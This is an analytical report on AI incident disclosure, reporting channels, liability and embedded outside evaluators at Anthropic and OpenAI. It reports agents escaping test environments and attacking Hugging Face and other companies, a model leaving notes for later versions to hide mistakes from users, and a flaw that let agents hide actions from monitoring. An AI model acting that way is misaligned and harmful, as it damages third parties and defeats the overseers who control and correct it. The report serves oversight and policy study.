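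A commenter on the LessWrong forum version, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. If companies would not agree to this, the commenter thought the law should compel them to accept such investigations after sufficiently severe incidents. The criticism of the terms is largely fair, but without the invitation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its agents' reasoning.

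METR wants future investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes that outsiders establish whether particular training runs caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts first, after a shorter investigation.

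The two developers' arrangements with METR reflect this trade-off between speed and scope. OpenAI had investigators in its offices eight days after its announcement, and they published 28 days later, but their scope was narrow. Anthropic was still discussing terms on 30 July and announced a signed agreement about six weeks later. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Both companies have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, whose work would go beyond investigating single incidents.

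Outside testers can also have incidents, as AISI did in its July tests. Anthropic's September assessment refers to an incident that AISI reported while testing Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to analyse that incident separately.

One contractor had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's break-ins. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore describes them as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. It places Meta's incident, in which a model hacked a real company during a safety test, in a wider pattern of poorly controlled tests. When a developer, a contractor and a government body all take part in testing, a promise by the developer alone doesn't establish which of them must notify the victim.

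### Counting only the known incidents

Anthropic has more rows in the first table than any other developer, and it would be easy to conclude that its models misbehave the most. But the table can include only incidents that became public. The number of known incidents is

K = N × d × s

where N is the number that happened, d is the share that anyone detected and s is the share of those that somebody made public. The figures in this example are invented.

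| | Incidents (N) | Share detected (d) | Share of those made public (s) | Known incidents (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 | 80% | 100% | 8 |
| Company B | 40 | 20% | 50% | 4 |

Company B had four times as many incidents as company A but appears to have had half as many. Nobody outside the companies knows d or s for any real developer, so the known incidents can't be used to rank developers by safety.

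After the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as severe as the four break-ins. The company then looked for less serious cases and found the ones it disclosed in October.

As the searches widened, the oldest known incident moved back from April 2026 to January 2026, and then to August 2025 if the State Department's dates are right. The long delays in the table therefore partly reflect thorough searches, since a company that never reviewed its old transcripts would have no 13-month delay to report. The delays are also incomplete for every company, because the incidents that have gone undetected longest are missing.

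The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, takes up one row, and so does a single false tip that a spam filter caught.

Rates would be more informative than counts. Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but this rate is uncertain because the search missed some relevant transcripts. Outsiders could compare developers fairly only if each reported the same kind of rate, based on equally thorough searches. A full answer to Casar's first question would have helped with that comparison.

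The public record appears to be incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic redacted an incident in its risk report. Claude, which read the unredacted account, judged the incident important and said that Anthropic could publish it in some form. California's suit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents, many more than the table lists for all four developers combined.

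Developers that disclose incidents also attract criticism they could avoid by staying silent. After its announcements, Anthropic received two letters from Casar and the complaint from Philadelphia. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded to the latest cases by warning the whole industry that notification was "not optional". Developers that had not searched their transcripts would have had nothing to report, and PJ Media points out that the force named no penalty for staying silent.

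Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same problems. If they did, and published their results, Anthropic's record might look less unusual.

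## Voluntary channels for reporting incidents to governments and competitors

When OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it alerted every other developer, the press, Congress and potential plaintiffs at the same time. A developer can also warn competitors or officials privately. This is less embarrassing and gives attackers less useful information, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer sent a warning.

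The table compares three such channels. CAISSI is the American testing centre CAISI under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. (In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in official documents where they had written "artificial intelligence".)

| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | Federal practices of October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force's process |
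|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Six member companies | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | AI developers |
| What | Flaws in models, threats to them, dangerous capabilities | Control incidents and near-misses | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems |
| To whom | The other members | CAISSI and the National Security Agency | The federal government |
| How fast | No published deadline | "As early as feasible", for public disclosure | Immediately, though the procedure was unfinished in mid-November |
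| Confidentiality | Confidential, with limits on use | Silent on legal privilege | Not announced |
| Known use | Jailbreaks and security flaws, without details | None known | None known |

### Sharing among competitors

The Frontier Model Forum's founding mandate of July 2023 included sharing safety information, but its members did not sign an agreement to do so until March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an exchange restricted to members. In testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed the same six members as in 2024, so xAI and the large Chinese developers are still outside the exchange.

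The agreement covers flaws that let someone bypass a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or skill at cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as testing their own models or repairing their own systems. A company that reveals a weakness therefore has some assurance that a rival won't exploit it commercially. Outsiders know less about what happens to a member that breaks the rules or never shares anything. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, says the full text wasn't public at the time, which left it unclear how the Forum would enforce the agreement, if at all.

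About a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their systems safer. The update doesn't count the exchanges or name the contributors, so all six companies may share regularly, or two may do nearly all the sharing. The update is still somewhat better evidence than membership alone, for which Wang and colleagues gave Amazon, Google and Meta credit in the White House scores.

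The agreement's categories do not include incidents, so a member could describe a weakness that its agent exploited without telling the others what the agent had done. The events of summer 2026 suggest that warnings about incidents did not spread far. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in late May, but Anthropic searched its own test records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. OpenAI may have shared something earlier, and Anthropic may have missed its relevance. More likely, OpenAI couldn't pass on the warning because its leaders had not yet understood it. In that case, a better agreement between the companies would not have helped much.

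Members seem more willing to share when they are protecting their own businesses. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog article that relays a Bloomberg report, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began exchanging methods in April 2026 for detecting Chinese attempts at distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The gain to each company (g in the earlier inequality) is large here because distillation lets a competitor copy some of what the company spent billions to develop.

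OpenAI was also talking to Anthropic and Google about safety more generally that September. Its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the talks had been under way for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment, and the article doesn't mention incident reports as a subject of the talks.

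Competitors that coordinate risk breaking antitrust law, which could be a reason to share less. But Lehane saw no need for a waiver, and the Forum says its arrangements comply with antitrust law. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The exemption might reassure cautious lawyers, but if OpenAI and the Forum are right about existing law, antitrust is a weak reason to withhold information about an incident.

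The Forum wants governments to keep information sharing separate from incident reporting, by which it means formally notifying an authority after a defined event. It favours narrow definitions for formal reports and voluntary channels for near-misses, and it warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The warning is sensible, but this arrangement also suits the Forum's members, who would decide which near-misses to disclose. The Forum also asks for deadlines that allow thorough analysis. The EU code already addresses most of this concern by accepting a short first report and later updates.

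### The Hiroshima framework

In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a reporting framework for the G7 countries' Hiroshima process. Participating developers fill in a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. At the launch the OECD named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that had pledged to take part, but it did not name Meta or xAI. The framework is useful for comparing policies, but it does little for incident-sharing because a company can answer the questions without reporting any incidents.

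### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary guidance consisting of ten practices for handling incidents while training or testing agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the guidance is mainly for organisations whose agents work on long tasks with little human supervision.

The practices distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents by the AI system's role. An AI agent acting without instructions causes a control incident, while a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. The invented cases below show where the definitions differ and overlap.

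| Event | Control incident | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's server | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment nobody authorised, using an account it was allowed to use | Yes | Probably not |
| An attacker's hidden instructions make an agent leak passwords | No | Yes |
| An agent prepares to leave its test environment, but a monitor stops it | Near-miss | Probably not |

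Excluding attacks that use hidden instructions makes sense if the aim is to learn when agents misbehave on their own. But in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves out a danger to the organisations agents attack, and that the document doesn't address those organisations. He has a commercial interest in the argument, since his company sells security services. Developers who follow the practices would, however, notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own investigators. His point is stronger when the developer doesn't notice the incident, because then the victim has to detect it alone.

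To classify an event correctly, investigators need to know what the agent read and did. The practices therefore call for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are complete enough to reconstruct the agent's actions and written reasoning. Operators should also keep whatever an investigation needs of the model's weights, the test environment and any actions the controls rejected. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a model from the same family as the misbehaving one might miss the same things. Investigators should also look for similar agents that were involved or that escaped the same controls.

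Hoefer notes that the guidance also calls for root-cause analysis and after-action reports. Before restarting, operators should rebuild whatever the agent compromised and check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should then record why they decided to restart and how much risk they accepted.

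The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. If OpenAI had followed this practice in July, staff would have had to explain to a senior leader why it was safe to resume the hacking evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

When an incident happens during training, simply penalising the behaviour the monitor caught may teach the model to avoid the monitor. Under the practices, recovery procedures should neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

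After meeting any legal duty to report, developers are supposed to send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the National Security Agency. The agencies want an explanation of what the agent did without permission and a list of the systems it compromised. The last practice is to tell the public "where appropriate", much as the Seoul commitments let companies decide when sharing was appropriate.

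CISA's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* invites any organisation that suffers a cyber incident to report it, so a company hacked by an AI agent can alert the government even if the agent's developer doesn't. This doesn't help with near-misses, which usually have no victim to report them.

CAISSI is poorly placed to use the reports it receives. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer considering a candid report might reasonably wonder who would see it. The main reason to ask for reports is to let other developers learn from them, which won't happen if CAISSI publishes nothing.

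Federal work on incident reporting is still early. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise NIST's main incident-response guide, study what AI incident reports should contain and set up a community for exchanging lessons. More than 400 people took part in the workshop behind these plans, so lack of interest doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

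A week before the agencies published their voluntary practices, the Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately. The Force called this a national security duty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reports by Anadolu and Axios. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

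The demand seems to have had no legal force of its own. As Fischer and Presta write, no US federal law clearly requires companies to report an agent's breakout, and a task force can't create that duty by announcing it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force held its first official meeting on 15 October without discussing new laws or rules. Two days later, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), its chair, Jay Clayton, cited Anthropic's visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which implies that reporting was not already compulsory.

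Companies may obey anyway, since the federal government can cause them trouble in other ways. Anthropic told the Force that the activity behind the visa applications had stopped. But a company that hides an incident under this arrangement breaks no clear federal reporting rule, and the penalty for hiding it (F in the inequality) depends largely on how angry officials become.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Force, is responsible for building the reporting system. It is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so it covers more than the federal practices, which focus on what agents do without instructions. On 4 November, Michael said the Force would publish all the laws and regulations that apply to AI labs within a week or two, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail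 laws*. He argued that without a framework the public could trust, Congress might pass a law that could "kill the industry".

He was still working out reporting protocols with the companies when the Force met on 12 November. The Force has 120 days from its first official meeting, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

### Who else can use a candid report

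Hoefer's main concern is that an honest report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. Suppose engineers notice on Monday that an agent has left its test environment but let the test continue. On Friday they learn that the agent has broken into a hospital's database. A good report would say when they first noticed the escape, which control had failed and why they let the agent keep running. Other developers need those details, but so does the hospital's lawyer, because they show that the company knew of the danger four days before it discovered the harm.

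The federal practices increase this risk, even though following them would improve investigations. The records companies keep under these practices could become evidence in a lawsuit. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* also predicts that the practices, though voluntary, will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. An after-action report that lists missing controls might then read like a list of the company's failures to take reasonable care.

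The same article advises companies to plan for privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, and suggests running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is ordinary legal advice, but it conflicts with the purpose of incident-sharing, because a company that produces an excellent analysis under privilege may hesitate to share it with victims or competitors for fear of losing the protection.

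Criminal charges are probably a smaller risk than lawsuits. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acts by itself. A report showing that staff knew what an agent was doing and let it continue could still strengthen a prosecutor's case.

A company also has to consider who else might see a report it sends to the Force. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. That task force organises criminal and civil enforcement and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, among other duties, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. In December it issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programmes, emphasising monitoring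 and independent testing (STL.News, *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's four leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI developers. None of this means the Force would pass reports to prosecutors, but a company's lawyers would want a written promise that it wouldn't.

Attackers could also use a public report to learn how to steer an agent past a monitor, but a private report avoids most of that risk.

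### Limits on liability

On 12 November, according to an anonymous official who spoke to Bloomberg, the Force urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Shorouk News covered the report in Arabic in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. In terms of the inequality, the Force was now proposing to lower the cost of disclosure, after spending October threatening to raise the penalty for silence.

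How much this helps depends on who the company is afraid of. In the first example, disclosure cost the company 5, a full safe harbour lowered this to 2, and the company had only 3 to gain from disclosing. Legal exposure therefore accounted for 3 of the 5. If federal agencies are responsible for a share x of that exposure and waive all of it, the cost of disclosure falls to

c = 5 − 3x

The company then discloses only if 5 − 3x is below 3, so x must exceed two-thirds. If it mostly fears private lawsuits or state governments, a federal waiver won't change its decision. The numbers are invented, but the limitation is real because a recommendation to federal agencies does not bind a hacked company or a state attorney general. The recommendation may also miss control incidents that are not cybersecurity incidents, such as an unauthorised payment.

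### GovAI's proposals, and the objection about negligence

GovAI, the research centre whose figures on delayed releases Smith cited, thinks the problem is larger than a lack of legal protection. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current regimes don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent outsiders investigate them or that the industry learns from them. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, yet the public did not learn of the recent cases through them. OpenAI did notify the EU about Hugging Face, but EU rules did not require an outside investigation.

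According to Hoefer, GovAI recommends extending reporting regimes to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. This seems to conflict with the Forum's preference for handling near-misses through voluntary sharing. The disagreement is mostly about whether companies would report near-misses without being required to. The Forum's update shows that its members voluntarily share some information, such as jailbreaks, but jailbreaks mainly reflect the skill of attackers. The Forum has published no example of a member sharing a near-miss from its own tests, which would reflect on the company's own controls.

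A duty to report near-misses could also produce many trivial reports, or very carefully worded ones, so early reports probably need some protection, such as confidentiality or a promise not to use the report itself as evidence. The EU's rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing is a mild form of this protection.

Legal protection for reporting may shield negligence, because a company that can escape liability by reporting an incident has less reason to prevent it. How serious this problem is depends on what the law protects. A rule that keeps the report out of court still lets the hospital in the earlier example sue over the break-in and prove its case from other evidence, including the company's original logs. A rule that limits liability for the incident itself goes much further, and could benefit a developer that ignored warnings for months as much as one that caught its agent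 within an hour. The Force's November recommendation appears to be of this second kind, at least as Bloomberg's source described it.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem by protecting only prompt reports and excluding companies that had ignored earlier warnings. But the second condition would bring back some of the original fear, because a company's report would often be the best evidence that it had ignored warnings. Confidential reporting in aviation faces the same difficulty. For AI incidents, the better compromise seems to be to keep the report out of court but let victims obtain the underlying logs, though companies would still have some reason to say as little as possible.

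## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In each of these channels, the developer decides whether to send a report. An embedded evaluator could learn of an incident directly, as long as the developer lets the evaluator look where incidents would show up and publish the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access on 12 September 2026, and both had signed up evaluators by mid-November. Anthropic's main evaluator got most of what the company had promised, while OpenAI's evaluators got noticeably less.

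### The pledges of 12 September

Amodei's pledge was the first of three steps in an essay about slowing AI development. He proposed that each developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would check, in Amodei's words, "at the level of nuts and bolts" that the company follows its safety practices and commitments. They would also report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent. Amodei also wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*,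 a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said that OpenAI "will do the same" on evaluators, tying its promise to Anthropic's instead of setting out his own terms. He also used the phrase "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

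As reported, neither pledge had a deadline. "Employee-like" is also vague, since a company's employees don't all have the same access. "Ongoing" is clearer, because a project that ends after a few months without a successor would not qualify.

### Why test more than the finished model

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. These tests are often rushed. According to KNKX's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for five business days but got four. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

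More time would help, but evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. An outsider testing through an external interface can't see this, even if the model behaves naturally. Some of the most capable models may have no public version to test. In November, Anthropic was using unreleased models internally, one of which had finished training in July.

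Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, plans to assess four claims about OpenAI's models. Together they show what finished-model testing can and can't cover:

| Claim | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data and records |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The model, ideally with its written reasoning |
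| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Logs of what they did inside the company |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | The model's reasoning and the monitoring system |

Only the second claim can be checked mainly by testing the model. The first is a real concern because OpenAI had earlier found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users.

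The strongest evidence for embedding evaluators comes from a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Tests of the model alone would have been unlikely to find this flaw, because it was in the monitoring. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

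GovAI recommends that embedded assessments start with the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and model alignment. It wants continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating urgent problems. It also argues that bringing evaluators inside allows stronger security, since sensitive material can stay on the developer's systems. In the pilot, for example, the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

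Even with access, the evidence is still hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood told the US broadcaster NPR, in a story republished by KNKX, that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings in which researchers tested a model. An embedded evaluator sees more settings, including real internal use, but still has to judge how a model will behave in new ones.

### The evaluators' minimum conditions

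On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter with over 100 signatories, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The number had passed 200 by mid-October. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. AI developers don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and don't make payment depend on the findings.
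2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the board, and the developer may redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety.
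4. Developers don't retaliate over unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators have the same relevant access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with employees. The exceptions are for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories include the chief executive of Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates models, and a member of METR's policy staff. They signed in a personal capacity, but both organisations have since reached agreements with OpenAI, so the letter was partly an opening position in a negotiation. That doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, and the first condition would also bar evaluators from some profitable consulting work.

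The fourth condition protects evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. Within three weeks, this omission had become important at OpenAI.

### The negotiations over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. That would have contradicted what both companies had said in September. By 8 October, Anthropic had softened its position in talks with some evaluators, according to one of them.

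The companies' main worry was that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. These measures address leaks without giving the companies control over a report's conclusions. The ban on working at two developers at once would be hard to staff, though, because the same few organisations evaluate several developers, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026).

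Trade secrets and safety evidence also overlap. If a new training method makes a model both more capable and harder to monitor, an evaluator can't fully explain the danger without describing the method. The company then has a legitimate reason to redact the passage that readers most need.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account of its position didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both replies would be consistent with a company asking for more in early October and later dropping the demand.

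On 14 October METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced terms for METR that largely met them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. It also mentioned a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not specify it.

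The researchers call this a pretext. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators, wrote that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

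The two accounts partly agree. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also reported from unnamed sources that the alleged misconduct involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The accounts differ on whether the researchers broke a rule in doing this, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI has published no evidence, though companies often keep personnel matters private for good reasons. The researchers couldn't easily prove that they shared nothing improper, so outsiders have little basis for deciding who is right.

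Whichever account is true, the case matters to embedded evaluation because employees who are unsure what counts as sensitive may now avoid evaluators altogether. Balesni says former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak. Evaluators are much less likely to discover a hidden incident if employees are afraid to tell them where to look.

The researchers asked OpenAI to stay committed to outside evaluators, and the company replied that it was finalising contracts. It announced the first four on 16 November.

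### What the companies agreed to

| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Access and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with employee-like access; no end date reported | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
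| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Model behaviour, adversarial testing | Still under discussion in October | Still under discussion in October |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors | Records and model versions from that run; no length reported | After redactions |
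| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Limited to that subject; no length reported | After redactions |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Embedded researchers; no length reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. CNA reports that evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access, and so far METR is the only one. Faculty, which Anthropic presented in mid-September as its first embedded evaluator, does not yet have the level of access Anthropic promised.

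Anthropic has given METR's staff company computers and office space. Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

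Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, but bank examiners represent a regulator, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain publicly but couldn't demand to stay.

OpenAI organised its programme by subject instead of by tier. According to its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible engineers. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the selected training run and the agreed access. OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees for security or technical reasons,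 or to protect intellectual property. The start date for Apollo's four months was not public when OpenAI announced the pilot.

### Interviews that need confirmation

Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

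Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two days during a training run. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it, subject to redactions. If nobody kept logs, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI won't, the public might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement relevant to monitoring.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be wrong and a damaging rumour in an evaluator's report would be hard to correct. Most careful investigators would want to check an employee's claim anyway, but they would normally decide for themselves when they had enough confirmation, and they could report one employee's account as unconfirmed. OpenAI's rule makes interview evidence hardest to publish in cases that left no written trace, where interviews are most useful.

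OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR, whose story Boise State Public Radio republished, that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern without management finding out. The restriction probably discourages more people so soon after the dismissals than it would have in September.

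### The terms against the minimum conditions

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independence | Mostly for METR; no for Faculty | Mostly for METR; doubtful for Goodfire |
| 2. Several kinds of expertise | Partly: three evaluators, but only one with full access | Yes |
| 3. Transparency, limited redactions | Mostly for METR; no for SecureBio | Partly |
| 4. Protection from retaliation | No protection reported | No protection reported |
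| 5. Access equal to senior risk staff | Close for METR | No |

METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations and relies on donations. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, so no single developer can threaten its income. But it uses free access to developers' models, and it has disclosed that some staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. It is much less independent socially than financially, which may be unavoidable in a field of a few dozen organisations.

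Faculty fails the first condition more clearly. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, and Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has a separate business deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. This is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators be financially independent of the developer. Anthropic says that pooled or government money should fund such work in the long term, and that it is paying for now because the work is urgent.

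*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But the main audience for its work will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It could still make OpenAI's models safer, even if the public learns little from it.

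OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the second condition. Four organisations with different specialities are likely to notice more than METR would alone, and a reader can compare their reports. But their subjects overlap little, which limits the advantage, because each may be the only outsider able to see its part of the company.

Anthropic's predefined categories for redaction are narrower than OpenAI's right to remove confidential information. Apollo's terms usefully bar OpenAI from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can still redact the evidence behind a conclusion, in which case readers have to trust Apollo, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. No time limit on redactions has been reported at either company, although the evaluators ask for one in their letter.

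Neither company has announced specific protection against retaliation. The best evidence that either tolerates criticism is Anthropic's treatment of METR. In May METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This one case can't show what would happen after a finding that threatened a product launch or a share sale.

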